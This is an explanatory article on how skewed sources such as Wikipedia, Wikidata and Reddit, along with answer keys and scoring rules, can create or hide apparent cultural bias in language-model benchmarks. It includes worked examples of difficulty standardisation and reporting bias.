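# Dataset bias and model bias in cultural evaluations built from websites and printed sources

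## What does a cultural evaluation measure, and what is dataset bias?

A cultural evaluation tests how accurately an AI model answers questions about the customs, values, people and works of different communities, and what preferences or assumptions about them appear in its answers. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. The rest are related systems that also take in images. People in most countries now use the same few models, and researchers want to know whether a model works as well for a user in Hanoi as for one in London. In a typical evaluation, they ask a model questions about several countries and compare the scores. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge in pictures and text, reports average accuracies of 46.80% for North Korea and 46.94% for Algeria, compared with 58.42%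 across all its regions, and links such gaps to how much material about each region appears in public training data.

That explanation may well be right. But a low score can also come from the questions, and separating the two possibilities takes some vocabulary.

Researchers in this field rarely define "culture". *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, found no paper that tried to do so explicitly. Instead, researchers choose a type of data as a proxy for cultural difference and sort it by country, region or language. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition that divides culture into what people produce (food, clothes, art), how they behave (rituals, festivals, sport) and what they think or know (values, norms, beliefs).

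### How researchers build a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. For a cultural benchmark, the phenomenon might be knowledge of Vietnamese festivals, the task might be answering short questions about them, and the metric might be the share of right answers.

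Suppose a team wants to compare a model's knowledge of festivals in Vietnam and in Britain. It first chooses a source, meaning the existing website, book, archive or exam that will supply the material. This team picks an online encyclopedia. Many benchmarks start this way. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 38.2% took items from human exams or other existing sources, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. The main alternative in cultural work is the community-written item, which members of the community concerned write for the benchmark.

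Next the team extracts its items. The encyclopedia's article on *bánh chưng*, a square rice cake for the lunar new year, mentions that cooks wrap it in dong leaves, so the team writes: "What leaf do Vietnamese cooks wrap around bánh chưng?" An article on Christmas yields a British counterpart: "What do British families pull apart at the Christmas table?" Real projects extract items in very different ways, but each can extract only what its source contains. For *EuraGovExam*, Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026) had annotators crop questions by hand from civil service exam papers without changing them. For *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) searched Arabic web text for phrases such as "sister named", collected the words that came next, and then paid native speakers to sort the results into Arab, Western and other.

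The team then sets the answer key, which lists the answers or labels that count as correct. Here, these are "dong leaf" for the first item and "crackers" for the second. The one-line key for the first item omits that some cooks use banana leaves when they cannot get dong leaves, and that the usual new year cake in southern Vietnam is a cylinder wrapped in banana leaf.

Of the benchmarks in the same review, 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact matching, in which a program accepts only a string identical to the one in the key. A model that answers "lá dong", the Vietnamese name of the right leaf, gets no mark unless the key lists that name too. This problem is not always serious. *WikiOriginQA* (2026), an automatically built question set, includes 108 questions from Japanese material. Exact matching marked 79 of GPT-5's answers to them wrong, and a manual check confirmed that most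 of the 79 were wrong.

Last, the team compares the groups. With 200 items for each country, it computes

accuracy(country) = correct answers for that country ÷ 200

gap = accuracy(Britain) − accuracy(Vietnam)

Benchmarks that cover many regions need a number that summarizes how much scores vary between them. *CultureForest* (2026), which covers 53 countries and regions, reports the gap between the best and worst regional scores and the standard deviation of the regional scores. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a gap of a few points is larger than chance in the choice of items would produce.

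### Four things that cultural evaluations score

The rice cake item tests **factual knowledge**, because someone can look up the answer. In items like this, bias shows as lower accuracy on questions about some communities than about others. Most of the regional rankings in this literature measure factual knowledge.

**Judgement of norms** is a different skill. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of judging whether a guest at a dinner party in Brazil acted acceptably by leaving food on the plate. They note that leftovers can signal abundance in China, but waste or dislike in the United States or Japan. CultureForest contains 5,378 problems about norms, each posed as multiple choice, as a series of separate yes-or-no decisions, and as an open question. A biased model does worse on some regions' norms, perhaps because it applies one region's etiquette everywhere. Other researchers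 ask a model for its opinions and compare the replies with national surveys. In that case, bias means that the model's opinions are closer to those of some populations than others. The answer key in these evaluations records what people approve of, and people within one country disagree about that.

Questions that measure **preference between cultures** have no right answer. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) took questions about food, family and leisure, removed the country names, and offered four reasonable options, each from a different culture. It counted how often a model chose each culture's option, divided by how often that option appeared, and scaled the results so that the twelve cultures' shares add up to 1. A model with no preference would give each culture a share of 0.083. Averaged over six models, the United Kingdom's share was 0.182 and the United States' was 0.170,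 while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria had 0.030 each.

An even split is a debatable standard. An option that came from Britain may also be an ordinary choice in many other places, so picking it is weak evidence of a preference for Britain. Naous and colleagues had a firmer standard for part of their test. They paired Arab names, dishes and places with Western ones and measured how often a model gave the Western member of a pair a higher probability of being the missing word in an Arabic sentence. For sentences that explicitly mention Arab culture, the figure should be near zero, but most of the models, which date from 2023 or earlier, scored between 40% and 60%. For neutral sentences, they declined to name a correct default because it depends on who the users are.

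A model can know about a culture without preferring its options. When Arora and colleagues added a one-line cultural fact to every option, the models' choices hardly changed. When they named the user's country, the models picked that country's option 43% to 57% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This suggests that the models could often recognise the local option but did not choose it when the country was not named.

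**Stereotyping** concerns the traits that a model attaches to people. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) define stereotypes as overgeneralised beliefs about a person's attributes based on group membership. Naous and colleagues tested for them by asking models for stories about characters with Arab or Western names and comparing the odds of each adjective in the two sets. "Poor" had higher odds in the stories with Arab names, and "wealthy" in those with Western names. The result is biased if the model associates a trait more strongly with one group than another, which can happen even if it answers every factual question correctly. The test items can also be flawed. *Lost in Translation* (2026) cites earlier findings that many items in widely used stereotype tests do not clearly express a stereotype, and that many items from an American test do not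 apply in Korea as written.

### Dataset bias, model bias and confounds

Dev, Sheng and colleagues define a bias measure as a metric applied to a dataset, so a fault in either affects the score. Dataset bias is a systematic skew in a benchmark's items, answer key or scoring that is present whichever model is tested. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, contains an unusually clear example. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) found that 117 of its 128 questions about Colombia ask when a municipality was founded, and traced all 117 to a single contributor. A model that is poor at founding dates will therefore appear to know little about Colombia, and a reader who counts questions by country will think that Latin America is well covered.

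Model bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats communities that remains when the test is equally fair to each. Such a test is hard to build because communities differ in many ways at once in the material that tests come from. A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of that factor. The two festival items differ in country, but also in popularity, meaning how widely known or documented a thing is. Researchers usually estimate popularity from page views, links or the number of language editions that describe the thing. Christmas crackers are far better known worldwide than dong leaves, so if a model gets the first right and the second wrong, those two answers cannot show whether it failed because the item was Vietnamese or because it was obscure. A fairer comparison for the dong leaf would be a minor British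 detail, such as the cloth in which cooks used to boil the Christmas pudding.

Models also learn from websites. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) distinguishes between representation bias, which enters when developers sample the population a system will learn from, and evaluation bias, which enters when they test it. One skewed website can produce both. Naous and colleagues trained very simple word-counting models on six collections of Arabic text and ran their preference test on each. Arabic Wikipedia scored as the most Western-centred of the six, mostly because so many of its articles deal with Western subjects. Their test also took many of its names and places from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, where the Arabic-labelled locations they found included about 9,500 in North America and 1,000 in the Arab world. They drew equal numbers from the Arab and Western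 sides for the main comparison, but this does not make the two sides equally well known.

A skewed source can affect the test, the model, or both. If only the test is skewed, a sound model can look biased. When the test and the training data have the same gaps, a real bias may go undetected. For example, if an encyclopedia covers only three famous Vietnamese festivals, a model trained on it will learn about those three, and a test built from it will cover no others.

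### Construct validity and the meaning of a gap

Social scientists have long used the term "construct validity" for whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea into the study of computer systems. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or, here, knowledge of a culture. To measure a construct, researchers must operationalise it, which means linking it to something they can observe, and every such link rests on assumptions.

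A clear example comes from American health care. Hospitals wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs in a special programme, and many of the models they used treated the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But cost also depends on access to care. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one system only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. The scores partly reflected access to care as well as need. A cultural benchmark built from an encyclopedia runs a similar risk because it uses documentation as a stand-in for what it is meant to measure.

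Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, which they say is always a matter of degree, and two of them matter especially here. Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. They warn that this agreement is not reassuring if the other measures share the same flaw. For example, two benchmarks built from one encyclopedia may agree only because they share a source. Discriminant validity is the extent to which a measure avoids picking up something else. EuraGovExam presents every question as an image, and Kim and colleagues found models that scored above 90% on Taiwanese and European Union questions but below 30% on Japanese ones. They suspect the cause is how models visually process particular scripts. If so, the gap has little to do with what the models know about Japan. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues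 reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for testing specialists, answered critics of American college admissions tests in *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019). It cited the profession's joint standards, which state that a difference between groups should prompt closer scrutiny of the test but does not in itself show that the test is unfair. Groups can score differently on a sound test because their schools are unequal. By the same reasoning, a low score for Algeria may be accurate because the model learned little about Algeria.

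The comparison with exams is limited, however. Students in different groups answer the same exam questions, so specialists can look for differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. In a cultural evaluation, a single model answers every question, and the groups are the communities that the questions concern. Each community usually has its own questions, so unequal difficulty could also explain differences in scores, as some researchers acknowledge. WikiOriginQA reports higher accuracy on questions from English articles, or about things that have an English article, and leaves open whether English coverage helps the models or the other questions are harder. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models averaged 62% on English questions and 48% on questions in Indian languages. The two sets came from different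 benchmarks, which may differ in subject mix, difficulty and translation, so the paper describes the 14-point gap as a difference between two test settings and does not claim that language caused it. It adds that isolating the effect of language would require a matched, translated set of questions.

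## How can a skewed source produce a false finding about a model?

A source can influence a model's score by two routes. On the first, researchers turn the source into questions and an answer key:

source → items and answer key → score

On the second, developers include the same website or book in the training data, and the model learns from it:

source → training data → model → score

Dataset bias enters on the first route, while the second is one way for a model to become biased.

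Comparing a model's results across regions is harder than comparing models. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary evaluation with the choice of model as the treatment, the rating of the answer as the outcome and the prompt as the confounder. Researchers can remove that confounder by giving two models the same prompts, but they can't do this when comparing regions that each have their own questions.

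### Unequal difficulty

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about well-known things and 40% of questions about obscure things, for both region A and region B. The model therefore has no bias between the regions. A team takes 100 items for each region from an online encyclopedia. Its articles on region A mostly cover famous landmarks and holidays, but one enthusiast wrote most of the articles on region B and described every village chapel. The sample for region A has 80 well-known items and 20 obscure ones, while the sample for region B has 20 well-known items and 80 obscure ones.

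score(A) = 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4 = 72 + 8 = 80%

score(B) = 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.4 = 18 + 32 = 50%

The 30-point gap comes entirely from the mix of well-known and obscure items. It equals the difference in the share of well-known items (0.6) times the difference in accuracy between well-known and obscure items (50 points).

To remove it, researchers can standardise the scores, which means calculating what each region would score with the same mix of items:

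S(r) = Σₖ wₖ × a(r, k)

standardised gap = S(A) − S(B)

Here a(r, k) is the model's accuracy on region r's items in difficulty band k. The weight wₖ is band k's share of the items in the common mix, and the weights add up to 1. With half the weight on each band, both regions score 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65%, so the standardised gap is zero.

Health statisticians have used this calculation since the nineteenth century to compare death rates in populations of different ages. *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, a guide by Curtin and Klein revised in 1995, gives an example in which the ranking reverses. One community has 50 deaths per 1,000 people and another has 40, but the first has far more old residents and a lower death rate in every age group. With the same age mix, the first community's rate falls to 42 and the second's rises to 52. School testing uses the same kind of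 weighted average. *DIF Detection and Description*, by Dorans and Holland (1992), gives the advice to "compare the comparable". In line with this, NCES, the US agency for education statistics, applies the average to pupils with matching total scores.

Recent evaluations typically find smaller differences than 90% versus 40%, but they are still large enough to matter. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected over 220,000 questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams and licence tests. They separated regional facts that major English reference works document reliably from those that mainly local sources record. Four commercial models were on average 14.5 points less accurate on the local facts. With item mixes as uneven as those of A and B, that difference alone would produce a gap of almost 9 points. The split between the two kinds of fact is approximate, since GPT-5.5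 assigned the labels and matched human annotators on 76% of a sample. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of factual questions, reports a similar difference, with average scores of 54.7 on easy and medium items and 38.9 on hard ones. In *ShadowBench* (2026), frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered over 98% of direct questions about well-known entities, compared with 78% for one niche set.

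Uneven mixes also occur in real datasets. In *WikiOriginQA*, 64.2% of the English items concern something that also has a Wikipedia article in another language, compared with 30.6% of the Japanese items and 15.4% of the Pashto items.

Standardising also has limits. The invented example has only 20 obscure items for A and 20 well-known ones for B. The variance formula in Curtin and Klein gives the standardised gap a standard error of about 7 points, so a real bias of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. They also advise against a single adjusted figure when the direction of the gap changes between bands. Suppose the model scores 95% on B's well-known items and 20% on its obscure ones, with A still at 90% and 40%. Equal weights put A ahead by 7.5 points, but if well-known items get 90% of the weight, B leads by 2.5. Researchers should then report the bands separately.

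The bands are also coarse, so two regions with the same mix of bands can still differ in difficulty. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built from many communities' riddles, the individual riddle accounted for about 60% of the variation that came from the benchmark itself, and the community for 13%.

Defining difficulty is a harder problem. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* scores each item by the share of other tested models that answer it correctly. If all those models learned little about region B, their shared failures would make its items look difficult, and standardising would remove the bias that researchers were looking for. Page views have a similar problem. Thin documentation makes an item obscure and also gives a model less text to learn from, so it contributes to both dataset bias and model bias. A standardised gap of zero means the model does equally well across regions on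 equally documented facts. People in region B may still get worse service if more of what they ask about is thinly documented.

### Wrong and dated answer keys

The answer key may contain more errors about one region than another. Suppose a team builds 100 items about an island from a foreign visitor's guidebook. The visitor watched a ceremony for tourists and wrote that islanders greet their elders with a bow, but at home they touch the elder's hand to their forehead. If 15 items contain mistakes like this, a model that knows the island well loses up to 15 points because its correct answers don't match the key. A model that learned about the island from the guidebook repeats the mistakes, and the test marks them correct. The guidebook then affects the score through both the answer key and the model's training.

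Other answer keys were correct when written but have since become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular factual benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. Among questions whose answers change over time, between 24% and 64% had outdated answers by July 2025. One key still listed China as the most populous country. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. These figures are approximate, because the system that looked up current answers was right in about 90% of the cases that annotators checked.

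An ageing answer key produces a false regional gap only when it becomes more outdated for some regions than for others, which a national reform can cause. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces and centrally run cities into 34. A key from 2024 places Hội An in Quảng Nam province, but the town is now part of Đà Nẵng. If 30 of a benchmark's 200 Vietnamese items depend on such changes, an up-to-date model can lose 15 percentage points on Vietnam and none on Britain. A model that learned the old boundaries loses no points, so the key hides its outdated knowledge. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from this reform, guards against both errors by storing the old answers beside the new ones and including places that the reform did not change.

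### Correct answers that the scoring rejects

Answer matching can fail even when the answer key is right. Suppose names in region B have several spellings in the Latin alphabet and the key lists only one. The scoring program marks 20% of the model's correct answers about B as wrong, so B's raw score falls from 50% to 40%. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 72% on well-known items and from 40% to 32% on obscure ones, which makes its standardised score 52%.

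| | Region A | Region B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Standardised score | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Raw score with marking errors | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Standardised score with marking errors | 65% | 52% | 13 points |

Standardising corrects the mix of items but leaves the marking errors in place, so a false gap of 13 points remains.

Losing a fifth of the correct answers is plausible. A manual check of GPT-5's answers to the Japanese questions in WikiOriginQA found that 43 of 108 were correct. Exact matching had rejected 14 of those 43, 10 of them because of spelling, so the measured accuracy was 27% instead of 40%. The check did not cover the English questions, so the effect of exact matching on the gap between the two languages is unknown.

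Longer lists of accepted answers would help, but the lists are more complete in some languages than in others. WikiOriginQA takes alternative names from Wikidata. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that 42.3% of the people it examined there have an alternative name in English, 18.4% in German and 8.2% in Mandarin. A model that answers in Mandarin will often have fewer accepted forms to match. *One Question Answering Model for Many Languages with Cross-lingual Dense Passage Retrieval* (2021) had already noted that Japanese writers can spell a foreign name in several ways. For the *MIA 2022 Shared Task* (2022), annotators in five languages each examined 30 questions on which no system had matched the answer key. Depending on the language, they attributed 1 to 10 of the 30 failures to correct answers missing from the key.

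The clearest measurement of the effect comes from mathematics. In *Mind the Gap... or Not*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested models on 250 school problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, but the scoring program had misread French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand, and some questions and translations were faulty. After the team corrected these errors, the gap fell to 1.2 points, or three questions. The program had also failed to read Bengali numerals. With all the corrections, the Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 45.2% to 91.2%.

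But even after the corrections, a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili, so some of its original gap probably reflected a real weakness in Swahili.

Looser matching has the opposite risk of accepting wrong answers. When scoring answers, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, ignored accents and word endings in some languages. It did not accept answers merely for being similar in meaning, because "cake" is close to "croissant" but may be wrong for what people in a given place eat for breakfast.

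### Overlap between the source and the training data

A model can answer test questions from memory if it was trained on them and their answers. Suppose a model would get 60% on a history exam it hasn't seen from either region. Region A posts its exam papers online with the answers, while region B publishes its papers only in print. If the model has memorised the answers to 25 of A's 100 questions, it scores 25 + 0.6 × 75 = 70% on A and 60% on B. The extra 10 points come from the training data. They reflect the model's memory of one exam and are weak evidence of how it would do on other questions about A's history.

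Material that a model memorises in one language can affect its results in others. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a model whose developers had trained it on a well-known translation test. Its scores were inflated even for language pairs outside that training, because it had memorised the sentences it needed to produce. Many cultural tests exist in several translations, but according to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), researchers still know little about how test leakage in one language affects scores in another.

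Training on a test's source text does not guarantee a high score. *Daisy* (Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) has 741 questions built from Wikipedia articles about works in Denmark's official cultural canon. The five models tested had almost certainly trained on Danish Wikipedia, but the best scored only 0.27 on a measure of word overlap with the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. Some questions are about details, such as the dimensions of an artwork or the number of notes in a piece of music, which a model may not retain from one article. Nielsen and colleagues think memorisation is much more likely for the Danish citizenship test, because its answers circulate widely online.

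Scores on reworded questions can also fall for reasons other than memorisation. Huang, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *MCEval*, interpret such falls as evidence of leakage. One of their questions describes a Japanese guest who gives a clock at a birthday party in China, where people consider that gift unlucky. They changed either the guest's nationality, which leaves the answer the same, or the gift, which reverses it. In English, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87% on the original questions about customs, 85% on versions with an irrelevant change, and 50% on versions with a reversed answer. A model that had memorised exact wording should have done worse on both kinds of rewrite. A tendency to see the same offence whatever the gift would explain the results at least as well.

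### Skews that hide a bias

Encyclopedia editors write about what they consider notable. Suppose they covered only the parts of region B's culture that foreigners already know. All 100 of B's items are then well known, and the model scores 90%, 10 points above its score for region A. Suppose also that the model's accuracy on obscure facts is 15% for B and 40% for A. B's score is still 90%, because no item tests those facts. A test with both kinds of item would have given standardised scores of 65% for A and 52.5% for B. Researchers cannot calculate that gap from the existing test, because the formula requires the model's accuracy on obscure items about B, and the test has none.

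Even a large source can leave out a lot. For *LLMpedia* (2026), researchers had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles and drew 1,000 at random. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. A test built only from Wikipedia would leave out the other 433, even though the researchers found usable evidence for 311 of them elsewhere on the web. Such omissions can make a model look better than it is. In INCLUDE-2.0, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 86.1% of questions about widely documented regional facts but only 72.5% of those about local facts, and a test limited to the first kind would produce only the higher score.

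Questions can also give away their answers. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) makes this criticism of a Basque test whose questions often name Basque people and places. If a question names a Basque village and only one option sounds Basque, a model can choose correctly without knowing the fact.

Fame is another such clue. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also more popular. A source that supplies mostly comparisons in which the larger item is more popular will therefore raise a region's score even if the model knows no more about that region. Lehmann and colleagues balanced their questions so that fame pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, but they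 caution that this protects only against clues researchers have thought to measure.

Two real effects can also pull a score in opposite directions. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested roughly 80 models on questions about local culture, in 13 local languages and in English. A model's score in Telugu depends on both its command of Telugu and its cultural knowledge, so they measured the effect of language separately, using general questions with no cultural content. On an ability scale that adjusts for item difficulty, the models did worse in Telugu and Nepali than in English by 1.22 on the general questions but by only 0.27 on the cultural ones. The difference of 0.95 suggests that the models could access cultural knowledge more easily through the local language, even though their cultural scores were higher in English. Native speakers checked the English translations,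 but a dish or ritual with no English name may still be harder to recognise in translation, which would account for some of the difference.

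## What skews do community websites carry into benchmarks?

The content of real websites depends on who volunteers and what interests them, as in the hypothetical case of the enthusiast who described every village chapel in region B. Benchmark builders often take facts from Wikipedia, and many take opinions, norms and everyday talk from Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums.

### Who writes Wikipedia

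By December 2025, Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages, only about 7 million of them in English. Yet the English edition has received 49% of all page views since late 2015 and attracts 45% of the more than 600,000 people who edit in a given month, according to *Wikipedia at 25*, a collection of statistics from the Pew Research Center (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026).

Most Wikipedia editors are men. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, surveys contributors every two years. *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), by Wiki Education, an organisation that recruits new editors, reports that 80% of respondents to the latest survey were men, 14% were women and 5% were gender diverse, though people could choose more than one category. In the United States, women make up 16% to 18% of contributors. Wiki Education's *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (2021)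 reports that Black and Hispanic people were severely under-represented among American contributors. A benchmark that compares whole countries would not reveal this kind of skew.

In 2011, Wikipedia reported that its editors were also concentrated in a few countries, with 20% in the United States, 12% in Germany and 7% in Russia. India, with 3%, was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America.

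All these figures depend on who answers the survey. The Signpost (2024), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, found a more even balance of men and women in the unweighted results of a different survey, which included readers as well as contributors. Language also affects who can answer. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights* questionnaire is available in 29 languages, including Catalan, Czech and Finnish, but none that originated in sub-Saharan Africa. Editors there can answer if they know English or French, but not if they work only in Swahili or Hausa, so the survey may undercount people whose absence it is meant to measure.

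### What Wikipedia covers

An unrepresentative group of editors can still produce a balanced set of articles, because people can write about cultures other than their own. A retired engineer in Stuttgart, for example, can write about funerals in Ghana. Researchers have to examine the articles to find out whether editors do this.

One method automatically sorts each language edition's articles into local and other subjects. An article counts as local if its coordinates lie where people speak the language, if its title names the place or the language, or if its categories and links tie it closely to such articles. In 2015, local subjects made up about 23% of the average edition across 40 editions. The share was 49% in Japanese and 47% in English. Manual checks of the sorting found about 8% false positives and 6% false negatives.

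Much of this local material exists in only one language. On average, about half of an edition's local articles had no linked counterpart in any other edition, and for Vietnamese the figure was 73%. The English edition, one of the few with broad coverage of other communities' subjects, had only about a third of their local articles on average. Other editions carried barely 5% of the local articles in English or German.

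A benchmark team's choice of Wikipedia edition can change its results. A team that builds Vietnamese questions from English Wikipedia misses most of what Vietnamese editors have written about their country. The articles it can use are probably about things foreigners already know, so its test may be too easy. A team that uses the Vietnamese edition will find more obscure local subjects, and its questions may be harder than those about Britain.

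The editions have grown since 2015, so the exact shares have probably changed, but English Wikipedia still leaves out a lot. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias* (Proven and Areia, 2025) found that the other 20 editions cite 1.5 million research publications that the English one does not.

The size of a Wikipedia edition is also a poor guide to how much speakers of its language have written. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest edition, with about 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025. A program called Lsjbot has created articles there in bulk, and the edition has few active users. In 2015, only about one Cebuano article in a thousand dealt with a local subject. A team that compared only article counts would wrongly conclude that Cebuano culture was better documented than German culture.

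### Who appears in Wikidata

Researchers often take names, places and answers from Wikidata. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* analysed its entries for 6.5 million people in August 2026. The first column of figures below covers only entries that state the relevant characteristic, and the last column gives the share of entries that do.

| Characteristic | Share in Wikidata | Comparison | Entries that state it |
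|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28.7% | 50% | 80.3% |
| Citizens of Western Europe or North America | 53% | 14% of world population | 38.3% |
| Born in a rural place | 2.5% | 27.4% worldwide | 28.3% |
| Not heterosexual | 75.5% | about 12% in surveys | 0.23% |

The citizenships recorded in Wikidata are strongly skewed, but the size of the skew varies by country. Norway has less than 0.1% of the world's people but 3.39% of the recorded citizenships. Indonesia has 4.07%, slightly more than its share of the world's population. A benchmark that draws people at random from Wikidata will therefore include many Norwegians, and it may include enough Indonesians too.

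Missing data make some of the other gaps hard to interpret. The rural figure leaves out 508,270 people whose birthplaces the software could not classify, often because the place had no coordinates. Villages probably lack coordinates more often than cities do. If all of those birthplaces were rural, the rural share would rise from 2.5% to about 24%, close to the worldwide figure. The true share lies somewhere between 2.5% and 24%. The classification also relies on a single modern map, so someone born in a village that later became a suburb counts as urban.

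The gender gap also has causes outside Wikidata. Women make up 0.16% of the military commanders in the database, largely because armies seldom let women command, so more balanced editing would not bring that figure to 50%. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, describes a similar confound in an earlier study that compared Wikidata's entries on male and female members of the European Parliament. Most of the differences were associated with the politicians' countries and with the diversity of the parliament and of Wikipedia's content, rather than being signs of gender bias.

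The language gap is clearer. Every person in the 2026 data had a name recorded in English, but only 18.2% had one in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili. Short descriptions were even rarer, at 8.4% in Hindi and 1.8% in Swahili. A team that generates the same test in several languages from Wikidata will run out of material in Swahili long before English.

### Wikipedia as a filter and a yardstick

Wikipedia can limit what a benchmark covers even when it isn't the source of the questions. In *CAIRE*, Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025) developed a way to score how relevant an image is to a given culture. To test it on rare subjects, they had GPT-4o propose concepts tied to groups such as African ethnicities, Native American tribes and the cities of Indonesia. They confirmed each of the final 68 concepts by matching it to an existing Wikipedia article. This check filters out concepts that GPT-4o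 made up, but it also excludes from the rare set any real tradition without a Wikipedia article.

*RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether background documents help a model answer questions about images from eight countries and caption them. All the documents came from English Wikipedia. A keyword search over some six million articles found ten candidates for each image, and human annotators judged how relevant they were. The annotators could suggest missing articles, but only from Wikipedia. Performance with the documents varied widely between countries. Some of that variation could come from how well English Wikipedia covers each country, such as Nigeria or Spain, and the rest from the models.

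Wikipedia also supplies the usual measures of popularity. Its page views understate how well known things are in China, which has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since April 2019. Many readers there use a similar site, Baidu Baike, and Mandarin Chinese accounts for only 3% of Wikipedia's views. A dish that nearly everyone in China knows may therefore have few views and end up in the "obscure" band. If a model answers questions about the dish correctly, its score on obscure Chinese items rises, and the standardised gap understates any bias against China.

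View counts for individual pages can also mislead. Seets and colleagues left the article on Cleopatra out of their rankings because Google's voice assistant had used the name as an example query, which inflated its views. Counting language editions instead of views makes bots a problem again. A small town's count rises by two if a bot has written about it in Cebuano and Swedish, even if nobody has read either article.

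### What Reddit records

Reddit accounts are pseudonymous, so researchers who want to know which communities wrote a set of posts usually have to infer it. Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025), in *SPLITS!*, did this for six groups: Black, Jewish, Catholic, and Hindu, Sikh or Jain users, along with teachers and construction workers. They began with forums that almost nobody outside a group would use, such as one for Catholic dating. They then gave each user a score:

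group score(u) = Σₛ log(1 + number of posts by u in forum s)

Because of the logarithm, posts spread across several of the group's forums count for more than the same number in one forum. Caplan and colleagues collected all Reddit posts by users who scored above a chosen threshold, a total of 9.7 million posts on 89 topics. As a check, they searched for statements such as "I'm a Catholic" and found that users with higher scores made them more often.

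Even this careful, well-documented Reddit sample is narrow. Its posts date from 2012 to 2018 and reflect active, English-speaking users. People who spend a lot of time in forums about their own identity may also feel that identity more strongly than others do, so the data may exaggerate the differences between groups. The method is also hard to apply to communities that have no separate space on the site. The team tried to add Korean users as a seventh group but found no forums exclusive enough.

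Their results also show a skew by topic that a list of user demographics would miss. Using word lists from earlier research, they counted features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Among Black users, these features appeared in 3.16% of posts about hip-hop and 0.33% of posts on professional topics. Among other users, the figures were 2.00% and 0.23%. Within each group, the features were about 9 to 10 times as common in hip-hop posts as in professional ones, but on the same topic they were only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as common among Black users as among other users.

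If a benchmark builder took Black users' posts from music forums and everyone else's from career forums, the builder would find a fourteenfold difference in language, mostly caused by the choice of forums. This is the same error as comparing region A's landmarks with region B's chapels.

### Reporting bias

People rarely write down what they consider obvious. A traveller posts about the insect stall at a market but not the rice next to it, and locals have little reason to mention the rice either. This causes reporting bias, a difference between how often something happens and how often people record it.

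If a share p of people follow a practice, and writers record it with probability r₁ and the alternative with probability r₂, then

recorded share = p × r₁ ÷ (p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂)

Suppose 5% of households in a town eat fried crickets for breakfast and 95% eat bread. Visitors write posts about 40% of the cricket breakfasts they see and 1% of the bread ones.

recorded share of crickets = 0.05 × 0.40 ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0200 ÷ 0.0295 ≈ 68%

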